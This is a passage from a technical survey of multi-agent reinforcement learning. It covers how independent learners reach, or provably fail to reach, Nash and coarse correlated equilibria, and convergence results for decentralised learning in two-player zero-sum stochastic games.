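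They get around this with inertia. All agents may update at the same time, but each keeps its old policy with some probability even when it has found a better one. Suppose the agents in the matching game have chosen A and B. If both always switch to the best response, they swap actions forever. If each switches with probability one half, they have a 50 per cent chance of matching in every round, because a match occurs when exactly one of them switches. The chance of still being mismatched after ten rounds is about 1 in 1,000.

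The agents still need accurate estimates to know their best responses, so Arslan and Yüksel divide time into exploration phases. During a phase, every agent runs Q-learning and keeps its policy fixed, apart from occasional random actions. This makes the environment stationary until the phase ends, when each agent updates its policy with inertia.

Arslan and Yüksel simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which a noisy state records whether both players cooperated in the previous round. The agents' policies formed an equilibrium after 26 per cent of updates with phases of 10 steps, 93 per cent with 100 steps and 99 per cent with 1,000. The agents see only the state and their own actions and costs, and they don't communicate, so the method meets the demands for limited observation and no messages. It relaxes the third demand, because all agents must begin and end their phases together. With phases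 synchronised in this way, they can prove convergence in a large class of games that includes all team games.

### Centralised training

A designer who controls all the agents can drop the demands of independence during training and limit what each agent observes only afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "centralized training with decentralized execution" and describes it as the dominant approach for cooperative agents. During training, a critic, typically a neural network that estimates values, may receive the full state and all agents' actions. After training, each agent acts on its own observation, and the critic is no longer needed.

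Experiments with a StarCraft benchmark cast doubt on the need for a central critic. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested independent PPO against the game's built-in AI. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion at a time, in this case 20 per cent. Each agent's critic used only local observations. The researchers compared the results with published figures for MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic. On three hard maps, independent PPO had median win rates of 80, 60 and 90 per cent, compared with 0, 9 and 80 per cent for MAPPO.

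Without clipping, performance was poor on all six maps in that test, and lowering the learning rate instead did not give the same benefit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping reduces some forms of non-stationarity. This is plausible, since clipping limits how much each agent's policy, which the other agents are adapting to, changes in one update.

However, these agents shared network weights, so they learned from pooled experience and were not fully independent. In a separate game with penalties for failed coordination, independent PPO fell into the same kind of trap as the learners in the climbing game. Its success in StarCraft therefore suggests that those battles don't contain the trap, not that PPO can escape it.

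Later comparisons favour neither approach consistently. In the route-finding tasks of *CAMAR* (2025), MAPPO performed best, followed by independent PPO. For two other algorithms, DDPG and SAC, adding a central critic lowered the success rate, possibly because the critic had to process a much larger input. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reports that MAPPO converged faster than independent learners and kept higher returns in a board game that mixes cooperation and competition. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a trade-off: training one network for all agents uses data more efficiently, while training separate networks lets each agent specialise but usually takes longer.

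Higher returns don't necessarily mean better coordination. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) studied agents that divide tasks among themselves, and counted how often several chose the same task, leaving all but one idle. Policies with nearly identical returns differed substantially on such measures. Penalising these conflicts during training changed the agents' coordination but barely affected their returns.

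*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) measured coordination directly. Two predators hunted two prey on a small and a larger grid, using either independent Q-learning or a central table of joint actions. Agents that learned centrally performed worse than independent learners in both roles on both grids, and the centrally trained predators coordinated no more than the independent ones. But a single predator could catch prey, so the task required less coordination than Tan's joint hunts.

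A weakness of the central learners was that each agent valued an action by averaging the joint table over all its partner's actions, as if the partner chose at random. In the climbing game, this rule would give a0 a value of −6.33 even with a perfect table. When both predators instead followed the best joint action in the table, they caught fast prey with unlimited stamina 42 per cent sooner on the small grid. This didn't help on the larger grid, where the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action.

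On the larger grid, the rule for breaking ties between equally valued actions determined which method won. Ties are common early in training because all estimates start at zero. Atif and colleagues note that a tie-breaking rule shared by all agents acts as a convention that coordinates them. If every agent is programmed to pick the first listed action in a tie, supposedly independent learners are therefore coordinated in advance.

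## What independent learners cannot achieve in general

Independent learners reach equilibrium in many games, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no learning rule in a very broad class can lead them to equilibrium in every game.

### A game of mismatching

The players in their model adjust their policies continuously. If $x$ stands for all the players' current policies and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff function, player $i$ follows

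$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F_i(x;\, u_i).$$

Player $i$ sees everyone's policies but only its own payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled. An independent learner sees even less. $F_i$ can be any smooth function and need not raise the player's payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell consider families of games in which each game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They require the policies to converge to that equilibrium from every starting point, and small disturbances near it to die out exponentially.

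Their example with finitely many actions is a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds earns $a_i$ with the first action and 1 with the second, where $a_i$ is close to 1, and a player who fails earns nothing. Let $x_i$ be the probability of player $i$'s first action. Player 3 is indifferent between its actions when $a_3(1 - x_1) = x_1$, so at equilibrium

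$$x_1 = \frac{a_3}{1 + a_3}.$$

Player 1's equilibrium policy thus depends only on player 3's payoffs, which player 1 doesn't know. The proof builds on this:

1. If all three $a_i$ equal 1, every player chooses each action half the time at equilibrium.
2. If $a_3$ rises to $0.52/0.48 \approx 1.083$, the equilibrium moves to $(0.52, 0.5, 0.5)$. The players must stay there once they reach it, so player 1's rate of change at that point is zero.
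3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. Its rate of change at $(0.52, 0.5, 0.5)$ must therefore be zero in the original game too, and the same holds for every other value of $x_1$ near one half.
4. Player 1 therefore never corrects its own drift, which means that $\partial F_1/\partial x_1 = 0$ at the original equilibrium. The same is true of the other two players.
5. These three derivatives form the diagonal of the matrix that governs small disturbances, and the sum of the diagonal equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. Disturbances die out exponentially only if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, but here they add up to zero.

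In the original game, for example, gradient ascent gives $dx_1/dt = 1 - 2x_2$, and the other players' equations have the same form. The eigenvalues are $-2$ and $1 \pm \sqrt{3}\,i$, so almost any small disturbance grows and the players spiral away from equilibrium. The argument also works for matching pennies if the family includes games with slightly different payoffs. In matching pennies, the eigenvalues of gradient ascent are $\pm 4i$, and the policies circle forever.

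Earlier negative results concerned particular kinds of learning rule, such as fictitious play, in which players respond sensibly to what they see. Hart and Mas-Colell attribute the failure to missing information. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the proof and makes the same point, that the player who has to find the equilibrium cannot see the parameters that determine it. A player who knows its own payoffs and everyone's policies can always check whether it is playing a best response, but it lacks a way to reach equilibrium when play starts elsewhere.

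The theorem covers only deterministic rules that react to the current policies and nothing else. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) describes uncoupled rules that reach the mixed equilibrium of the same game by keeping extra internal variables. The average policy in WoLF-PHC is a variable of this kind, so the theorem doesn't cover that algorithm.

### Random search with a short memory

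In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), the players act in rounds, see one another's actions and may randomise. Randomness alone is not enough. Suppose each player's choice depends only on its own payoffs and the last round, and take this game:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
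| **Player 1: C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is for both players to play C. In every cell, at least one player is already playing a best response. That player must repeat its action, because the other player's payoffs might make the current cell the only pure equilibrium, in which case the rule would have to stay there. So at most one player can change its action in any round. If neither is playing C, they can't both switch to it at once. If one is playing C, the other is already playing a best response and doesn't switch. The players therefore never reach the equilibrium unless they start there.

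Independent learners can still succeed in many games. Two players who remember only the previous round can do so if each always has a unique best response and the game has an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when the number of players grows much faster than the number of actions, a simple rule succeeds in all but a vanishing share of the generic games that have such an equilibrium.

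Players who remember only the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. A player repeats their action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and their own action is a best response to the others'. Otherwise, they choose at random. Since all the players see the repetition, they all test their actions in the same round. If the actions form an equilibrium, everyone repeats them forever. If not, at least one player's action is not a best response, and that player chooses at random again.

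The search can be very slow. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. If only one of these is an equilibrium, the players have to play it by chance twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds.

Mixed equilibria need more memory. If players recall the actions from enough past rounds, they can make the long-run frequencies of their actions approach an approximate equilibrium. But they can't guarantee that the policies they use in each round do so, however many rounds they remember. Suppose player 1, who wants to match in matching pennies, recalls ten rounds, and both coins showed heads in all of them. This sometimes happens even if both players randomise evenly, and player 1 should then continue to randomise. But if player 2 earned more from heads whatever player 1 did, the equilibrium would be for both to show heads every time. Player 1 has the same payoffs and the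 same memories in both games, so it can't play its equilibrium policy in both.

A player that can store a little more than recent actions avoids this problem. Hart and Mas-Colell let each player record that the search has succeeded and then keep the policy it found, whatever happens later.

### Hypothesis testing and regret testing

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had already designed uncoupled rules that search at random. Young's survey describes two of them. In one, called hypothesis testing, a player draws a model of the opponent's policy at random, plays a smoothed best response to it, and occasionally compares the model with the opponent's actions over a long sample. If they differ too much, the player draws a new model. The firms in Wang and Wu's study of collusion learn in a similar way.

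Regret testing doesn't need a model of the opponent:

1. Draw a policy at random from a fine grid.
2. Play it for $s$ rounds.
3. Work out how much more each single action would have earned on average over those rounds.
4. If some action would have earned more by over $\tau$, draw a new policy. Otherwise keep the current one and test again.

Suppose the matching player in matching pennies draws a policy of showing heads with probability 0.3 and the opponent shows heads with probability 0.6. The player then averages −0.08 a round, whereas showing heads every time would earn 0.2. The regret of 0.28 exceeds $\tau = 0.1$, so the player draws a new policy. A player who sees only its own payoffs can estimate these regrets by occasionally trying other actions, so independent learners can use the method.

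In any two-player game, if $s$ is large enough, the grid fine enough and $\tau$ small enough, the players are within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium in at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of rounds. If they also tighten the test slowly enough over time, their policies converge in probability to the set of equilibria. Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi later modified the method so that the policies converge with probability 1.

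Young contrasts these rules with a 2001 theorem about perfectly rational players, who best-respond at every step to their forecasts of one another. If each player's payoffs come from a continuous range that the others can't narrow down, there is a positive chance that someone never learns to predict the others and that play never converges to equilibrium. Hypothesis testing avoids this because its players optimise only approximately. Young concludes that a "fine line" separates the possible from the impossible in this field, and that where it falls depends on what players know, how exactly they optimise and what counts as convergence.

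Both rules rely on players sometimes drawing policies that look bad. Hart and Mas-Colell show that even forbidding only the action that currently looks worst can make the search fail. In Jordan's game, where each player has two actions, this restriction leaves only best responses, and play cycles. Random search also favours some equilibria over others. In the block-based search that Hart and Mas-Colell use for mixed equilibria, a player with two actions has 252 ways to fill a ten-round block with five of each, but only one way to fill it with ten of the first, so the players are more likely to find an equilibrium that mixes evenly.

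### How many rounds equilibrium takes

Hart and Mansour (2007) proved in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* that in some games no uncoupled rule, however clever, can find an equilibrium quickly. Each player starts with only its own payoffs. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that this is also the standard starting point in communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the data. Players who communicate only through their actions exchange few bits per round, so if finding an equilibrium requires many bits, it also requires many rounds. Conitzer and Sandholm first made this connection in 2004, for two-player games.

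Hart and Mansour's proof uses the known result that two people who each hold a subset of a set $S$ must exchange $|S|$ bits in the worst case to find out whether their subsets overlap. Here $S$ is the set of $2^n$ joint actions of $n$ players with two actions each. The players are split into two groups, and each group is given a secret subset of $S$. When the joint action lies in a group's subset, all its members earn 2, the most they can. When it doesn't, two of them play matching pennies for smaller stakes, so one of them always wants to switch. An equilibrium in single actions therefore exists only if the two subsets overlap, and finding one, or establishing that there is none, takes at least $2^n$ bits in the worst case. The players exchange at most $n$ bits per round, so they need at least $2^n/n$ rounds, which is about 36 million for 30 players.

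The bound for mixed equilibria is also exponential in the number of players. The difficulty comes from the Nash requirement that players randomise independently, not from the size of the payoff tables, which also grow exponentially. Hart and Mansour show that the players can reach a correlated equilibrium with a number of bits that is only polynomial in $n$. In a correlated equilibrium, a random device privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. At the doorway, a traffic light that lets one robot through at a time would be such a device.

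*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) extended the bounds to approximate equilibria and to players who may randomise. For some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, reaching an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium takes at least $2^{\varepsilon n}$ bits of communication with $n$ players and two actions each, and at least $N^{\varepsilon}$ bits with two players and $N$ actions each. The first bound still holds if a share $\varepsilon$ of the players may act arbitrarily. In the proof, finding the equilibrium requires finding the end of a line through an enormous network. Each player has half the information about where the line goes next, so together they cannot find its end quickly.

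Two players with payoffs between 0 and 1 can reach a rough equilibrium, with an error of about 0.38, using very little communication. Checking a proposed equilibrium also takes little communication. Like most results of this kind, the lower bounds describe the hardest games and don't show that reaching equilibrium is slow in a typical game. However, Hart and Mansour construct a probability distribution over games for which the average communication is exponential.

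### An impossibility without hidden payoffs

In the theorem of Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, the players may know everything about the game. Their policies must evolve deterministically and continuously, and must stay put at every Nash equilibrium. Convergence means that some continuous function $V$ of the policies falls whenever the players are not at equilibrium, and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They prove that no dynamics of this kind converge in the following game:

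| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Player 1: C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria form a closed loop with six corners: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B), (C, A) and back to (A, A). Along each side, one player moves between two equally good actions. If $V$ existed, the dynamics would gradually draw the whole space of policies into a thin tube around this loop. That is impossible because the tube has a hole, and a continuous process of this kind can't create a hole in a space that has none.

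The result depends on how one defines convergence. Milionis and colleagues describe dynamics in which every path ends at a point on the loop. These dynamics don't satisfy their definition, because tiny nudges could repeatedly carry the players along the loop to a point from which they flow back across the middle. A designer whose programs are subject to rounding errors could reasonably worry about this, but it is a weaker failure than never reaching equilibrium.

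The game is also exceptional, because a small random change to its payoffs almost always destroys the loop. In any game without such coincidences (a nondegenerate game), convergence is easy to arrange with a rule that moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium and slows to a halt at any other equilibrium on the way. But someone has to compute the chosen equilibrium first, which is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, such as finding the other end of a line through a huge network in which looking up a point shows only its neighbours. A fast algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for the whole class, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

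In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, an earlier version of the work, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) found that the impossibility also holds for approximate equilibria, with errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This approximate result applies to a set of games with positive probability, but only if convergence means that the dynamics' long-run behaviour covers exactly the approximate equilibria. Neither the exact nor the approximate result applies to random dynamics. Even learners that jump to random policies eventually come close to an equilibrium, though this can take exponential time.

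*Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) examines whether convergent dynamics for nondegenerate games can be practical. It studies three families, including the one that moves toward a chosen equilibrium. If a computer could quickly calculate the next step for any of the three, complexity classes that researchers believe to be different would be equal. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjecture that something similar holds for all convergent dynamics, but explain why the usual proof methods probably can't establish it. Even if each step were easy to compute, the players might need exponentially many steps, so fast steps wouldn't contradict the hardness of finding equilibria.

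### Coarse correlated equilibria and games with several states

Since Nash equilibrium is so hard to reach, much of the theory aims for a weaker target. A probability distribution $\varphi$ over joint actions is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no player would earn more by committing to a single action in advance while the others follow $\varphi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \varphi}\,[u_i(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \varphi}\,[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i'.$$

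In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a player sees its recommendation before deciding whether to deviate. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a device picks one of the three moves with equal probability and tells both players to throw it. Every round is a draw, and committing to any one move would also earn zero on average, so the device's distribution is a CCE. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to throw rock knows the opponent will throw rock too and would rather throw paper.

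Independent learners in a repeated game can reach the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs). If every player's average regret vanishes, the empirical distribution of their joint actions approaches this set. Young notes that the set describes average behaviour under a wide variety of adaptive rules.

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) explain in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that the equivalence does not hold in stochastic games. To measure regret, a learner has to compare its reward with what another policy would have earned, but that policy would have led to other states, where the opponents might have acted differently. For example, a robot that passes 20 forks in every episode has about a million possible routes. If the other robots' policies stay the same, it can combine what it learned at different forks in different episodes, as Q-learning does.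 If their policies change between episodes, what it learned in one episode may not describe the environment it faces in the next.

Yorulmaz and colleagues review three limits from earlier work:

- Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2023 that computing a stationary CCE in discounted general-sum stochastic games is PPAD-hard.
- Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Sham Kakade showed in the same year that, in general-sum games with a fixed number of steps, having independent learners achieve no regret is also PPAD-hard.
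- When opponents may be adversarial, work by Tian and colleagues in 2021 and Liu and colleagues in 2022 identified computational and statistical barriers to no regret. A statistical barrier is a shortage of informative data, which extra computing power can't overcome.

A CCE is easy to find with one state but hard to find with several, and a special case helps explain why. Suppose the players take turns, so that only one of them acts in each state. With stationary policies there is then nothing to correlate, so a stationary CCE is a stationary Nash equilibrium. Finding a stationary CCE in general is therefore at least as hard as finding a stationary Nash equilibrium in games where players take turns.

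Policies that change over time avoid the first of these limits, but Yorulmaz and colleagues prove another limit that applies to them. Assuming that PPAD-hard problems take close to exponential time, they show that for every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can find sufficiently accurate CCEs that mix only polynomially many sets of policies. This limits independent learners because their history after $T$ episodes is a mixture of at most $T$ sets, and if they all reduced their regret fast enough, that history would be such a CCE. The theorem does not rule out running times that are longer than polynomial but well short of exponential, and the same paper gives an independent algorithm in that range.

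Another way around these limits is to aim for a different kind of equilibrium. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) uses one in which players are risk-averse and don't optimise exactly. If these two traits are strong enough and the discount factor is not too high, each state's game has exactly one such equilibrium, and small changes in the payoffs change it only slightly. A form of Q-learning then converges to it in every two-player discounted game. But each update requires solving for an equilibrium that depends on both players' estimated payoffs, so the learners are not independent. They also don't settle on exact best responses, so the result doesn't establish rationality in Bowling and Veloso's sense.

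### The price of convergence

None of these theorems prevents an independent learner from being rational, and Q-learning is both. The difficulty arises when the learner must also converge in self-play in every game. As shown earlier, rational learners that settle are at a Nash equilibrium, so a rational algorithm that always converges in self-play is a method for finding equilibria and is subject to the limits on such methods. If it is uncoupled, it will need exponentially many rounds in some $n$-player games.

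AWESOME avoids this because it knows all the payoffs. WoLF-IGA also relies on information about the opponent, though less obviously. It uses an equilibrium policy as a benchmark, and in a game like matching pennies, that policy is the one that makes the opponent indifferent between its actions, so the benchmark depends on the opponent's payoffs.

A rule can also reach equilibrium in self-play without being rational. Against the opponent who throws rock 80 per cent of the time, a player using Hart and Mas-Colell's two-round rule never settles on paper, because the opponent's occasional paper or scissors always restarts the player's search. Regret testing does better because against a fixed opponent it tends to keep policies whose regret is below $\tau$, but with a constant $\tau$ it learns only an approximate best response.

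The problem changes considerably if an algorithm need not converge in every game. In a two-player zero-sum game or a team game, a player who knows its own payoffs knows everyone's. The argument from Jordan's game does not apply there, because it requires changing player 3's payoffs without changing what player 1 sees.

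## What independent learners can be guaranteed

The strongest guarantees for independent learners are for two-player zero-sum stochastic games. Several algorithms for these games have been proved to converge in self-play and to be rational in some sense, even though each player sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. The proofs differ in what converges and in how much the players must have in common before learning starts.

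### Slow values and nearly fixed games

Most of these proofs split a stochastic game into one matrix game per state. If $v(s')$ is player 1's estimate of what state $s'$ is worth, the game it faces in state $s$ has the payoffs

$$M_s(v)_{ab} = R_1(s,(a,b)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,(a,b),s')\, v(s').$$

If $v$ were fixed, this would be an ordinary repeated game, and independent rules that converge in zero-sum matrix games would work. But $v$ has to change because the estimates are wrong at first. Suppose the players play matching pennies in some state, and two heads also lead to another state worth $v$, while every other outcome leads to states worth nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, player 1 shows heads at equilibrium with probability $2/(4 + 0.9v)$. If its estimate of $v$ jumps from 0 to 2, the equilibrium moves from 0.5 to 0.34, and what the players had learned in this state is out of date. If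 the estimate instead rises by 0.001 per visit, the equilibrium moves by only about 0.0001 each time, and the players can keep up.

The players therefore update their value estimates more slowly than their policies. The estimates still converge to the correct values because, as Shapley showed in 1953, replacing each $v(s)$ with the value of its matrix game multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 such updates cut the error to less than a tenth of its original size.

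Independence complicates convergence proofs because each player keeps its own estimates. Player 1 may value the next state at 2 while player 2 values it at −1. The matrix game they are learning is then not zero-sum, so the convergence results for zero-sum games don't directly apply. A proof has to show that the sum of the two players' estimates converges to zero.

A player using two learning speeds is different from two players learning at different speeds. In a method that Constantinos Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich published in 2020, both players follow independent policy gradients, but one must learn more slowly than the other, so someone has to decide which player that is. Only the slower player's policy provably converges.

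### From correct values to convergent policies

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, gave both players the same role. Each keeps a value $v(s)$ for every state and an estimate $q_s(a)$ for each of its own actions there. It draws its action from the softmax rule used in cautious fictitious play, which favours actions with high estimates, and then updates

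$$q_s(a) \leftarrow q_s(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\pi_s(a)}\bigl[r + \gamma v(s') - q_s(a)\bigr], \qquad v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \beta\Bigl[\sum_b \pi_s(b)\,q_s(b) - v(s)\Bigr].$$

A player learns about an action only when it takes it, and dividing $\alpha$ by $\pi_s(a)$ makes up for this. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an action with probability 0.8 gets steps of 0.0125 and one with probability 0.1 gets steps of 0.1, so both estimates move equally fast on average.

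The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ must go to zero, but it may do so very slowly. Sayin and colleagues used $\alpha = c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta = c^{-1}$ at the $c$-th visit to a state in their simulations, so after a million visits the values still move a quarter as fast as the action estimates.

Under the theorem, the value estimates converge to the equilibrium values with probability 1 if the softmax temperature falls to zero slowly enough and every state stays reachable whatever the players do. If the temperature stops at a small positive number, the estimates end up close to those values. For policies, the guarantee applies to a weighted average of past play. Bowling and Veloso's convergence criterion requires the current policies to converge, which the theorem does not establish.

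Sayin and colleagues prove that their learner is rational under two conditions on the opponent's strategy. It must be stationary at least in the limit, as Bowling and Veloso require, and it must also give every action some probability. The learner's values then approach those of a best response, and its averaged policy converges to a best response.

The decentralized Q-learning dynamics do not require players to coordinate learning phases, and a player need not know that the game is zero-sum or that it has an opponent. The *Supplementary Materials for “Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games”* emphasize this contrast with earlier methods, including one in which player 1 keeps its strategy fixed while player 2 works out a best response. But the convergence theorem assumes that both players use the same learning rule with the same step sizes and temperatures.

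Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, proved that the players' current policies converge, a property known as last-iterate convergence. In every state, the players use an optimistic form of gradient ascent. Away from the boundary, each update is twice the current gradient step minus the previous one, which anticipates where the opponent's policy is heading. In matching pennies, ordinary gradient ascent with a constant step size spirals away from the equilibrium, while the optimistic version spirals towards it. With a step size of 0.05, the optimistic version soon shrinks the squared distance from equilibrium by about 4% per step.

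To run this from their own rewards, the players hold their policies fixed for a long stretch, average what they observe, and then update together. The stretch's length depends on the accuracy they want and on a bound on how long it takes to get from one state to another. The players in effect share a common phase, and they need to know something about the game to set its length.

Wei and colleagues derive rationality from convergence. A learner that never observes its opponent's actions can't tell a stationary opponent from a feature of the environment. Against the opponent who favours rock, the learner is in effect playing a game in which the opponent has one action and the learner's three actions earn 0, 0.7 and −0.7 on average. A player with one action trivially follows every algorithm, so the self-play theorem applies, and the learner's equilibrium strategy in the one-action game is its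 best response in the original. This argument works for an opponent whose policy is fixed from the start. Wei and colleagues say the algorithm also handles opponents who only approach a stationary policy, but their theorem doesn't include that case.

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) removed the phases. Each player learns the payoff only of the action it took ("bandit feedback") and updates after every round. It adds $\epsilon_t \ln x(a)$ to the estimated loss of each action $a$, where $x(a)$ is the action's current probability. With $\epsilon_t = 0.1$, this lowers the loss of an action with probability 0.01 by 0.46, but that of an action with probability 0.5 by only 0.07. Rare actions become more attractive, which makes the probabilities more even and stops the cycling. The added term also shifts the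 point the policies converge to, so $\epsilon_t$ has to shrink over time. In games with one state, it shrinks as $t^{-1/8}$ and is still 0.1 after 100 million rounds.

Here, the duality gap measures distance from equilibrium as the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to best responses. The gap falls as $t^{-1/8}$ in one-state games and as $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ in games with several states, where the designer may choose any positive $\nu$. Reducing $\nu$ improves the second rate but increases another factor in the bound, $L^{2+1/\nu}$, where $L$ is an upper limit on the expected travel time between states. With $L = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1$, that factor is $10^{12}$.

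Their definition of rationality, like Bowling and Veloso's, covers opponents whose policies converge, but they support it by citing the argument about one-action games. An opponent whose policy is still changing doesn't correspond to a fixed one-action game, so the definition is somewhat broader than the argument justifies.

Cai and colleagues also study games in which some states may be hard to reach. For these games, they prove what they call path convergence, at a rate of $t^{-1/10}$. It measures the gap only in the states the players visit, assuming that everyone plays an equilibrium afterwards. Over a long run, the players are therefore close to equilibrium in nearly every round, but the result guarantees nothing about states they rarely visit.

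In *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) returned to the softmax rule and bounded both its error and the number of rounds it needs. In each state the policy moves a little towards a smoothed best response, while the players replace their value estimates only once every $K$ rounds. In a one-state game, smoothing leaves an error of up to $2\tau \log m$, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $m$ is the number of actions. A precise answer therefore requires a low temperature, but then the players almost stop exploring. With three actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and $\tau = 0.1$, the probability of the action with the lowest estimated value may fall to about one in a billion, and the number of rounds in the bound grows exponentially with the accuracy. Mixing in a uniformly random choice with probability $\tau$ keeps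 the probability of every action above 3 per cent in this example. With this change, the players need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ rounds to bring the expected gap down to $\varepsilon$.

Chen and colleagues call their learner rational in the sense that it converges to "the (smoothed) best response" to an opponent who is stationary, at least asymptotically. The response is smoothed because, at a fixed temperature, the learner keeps giving some probability to inferior actions. They also describe the learning as free of explicit coordination, but both players update their values after the same $K$ rounds, so they share an update schedule.

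### Zhang's algorithm

In October 2026, Zhang published an algorithm that converges faster than all of these and satisfies the payoff-based wording of rationality given earlier. Each player sees the state, its own action and its own payoff. It also knows $\gamma$ and the list of states, how many actions each player has, and that the game is zero-sum with player 1's rewards between 0 and 1. Unlike the learners of Sayin and colleagues, it therefore knows that it has an opponent, but it never observes the opponent's actions.

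A player stores a policy $p_s$ and a fast average $z(s)$ for each state, a slow value estimate $w(s)$, and a temperature $\tau$. Scaling by $1-\gamma$ keeps the values between 0 and 1. Play divides into "covers", each ending when the players have acted in every state at least once.

1. After each round, the player forms the target $Y = (1-\gamma)r + \gamma w(s')$, where $r$ is player 1's reward. Player 2 can work this out because its own payoff is $-r$.
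2. It updates the policy in the state it has just left, treating $Y - w(s)$ as good news if it is player 1 and as bad news if it is player 2.
3. It updates the fast average, $z(s) \leftarrow (1-\kappa)z(s) + \kappa Y$.
4. At the end of a cover, it moves each $w(s)$ towards $z(s)$ by $\beta$ times the difference, counting any difference larger than $\tau$ as $\tau$.
5. It then lowers $\tau$ slightly, and by less if some $z(s)$ is still far from $w(s)$.

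The policy update in step 2 has to cope with very noisy information. The player scales the surprise $Y - w(s)$ into a loss $\ell$ between −1 and 1 and estimates the loss of the chosen action as $\hat g_i = \ell/p_i$, with zero for all the others. This is correct on average but enormous when $p_i$ is small. The new policy is the distribution $u$ that minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \hat g_i u_i + \alpha\theta\,\Psi(u) + \sum_i \left[\frac{u_i}{p_i} - 1 - \log\frac{u_i}{p_i}\right], \qquad \Psi(u) = -\sum_i \log u_i,$$

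subject to a small minimum probability for every action. The function $\Psi$ is the log barrier, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The first term favours actions that did well, the second pulls the policy inwards with a strength $\theta$ that falls with $\tau$, and the last keeps the new policy near the old one.

The last term measures change relative to the old probability, which reduces the effect of noise. Suppose an action of probability 0.01 does well, with $\alpha\ell = -0.05$. An ordinary gradient update to its probability would be $0.05/0.01 = 5$. The log-barrier step instead divides the probability by about 0.95, giving roughly 0.0105.

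The three step sizes are linked so that the averages $z$ move fastest, the policies more slowly and the values $w$ most slowly. When $\theta$ is 0.01, a policy step is at most a hundredth of an averaging step, and a value step is at most a hundredth of a policy step. The algorithm of Cai and colleagues uses a single estimate both to average out noise, which requires fast updates, and to define the matrix games that the players are learning, which requires slow ones. Zhang uses $z$ to average out the noise and $w$ to define the games. Because $w$ changes only at the end of a cover, the players also act at least once in every state's current game before that game changes.

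The theorem requires the limit $L$ on expected travel times to hold under every pair of stationary policies, though the players needn't know its value. This excludes many natural games, such as a zero-sum version of the doorway, where two robots that both wait forever would never leave their state. A game that restarts in a random state one round in a hundred does qualify. With five states, each restart has a one in five chance of landing on any given state, so $L$ is at most 500.

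If both players run the algorithm, then for any $\delta > 0$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the duality gap of their current policies satisfies

$$\text{gap at round } t = \tilde O\!\left((A+B)\left[\frac{L+1}{(1-\gamma)^9\,(t+1)}\right]^{1/4}\right)$$

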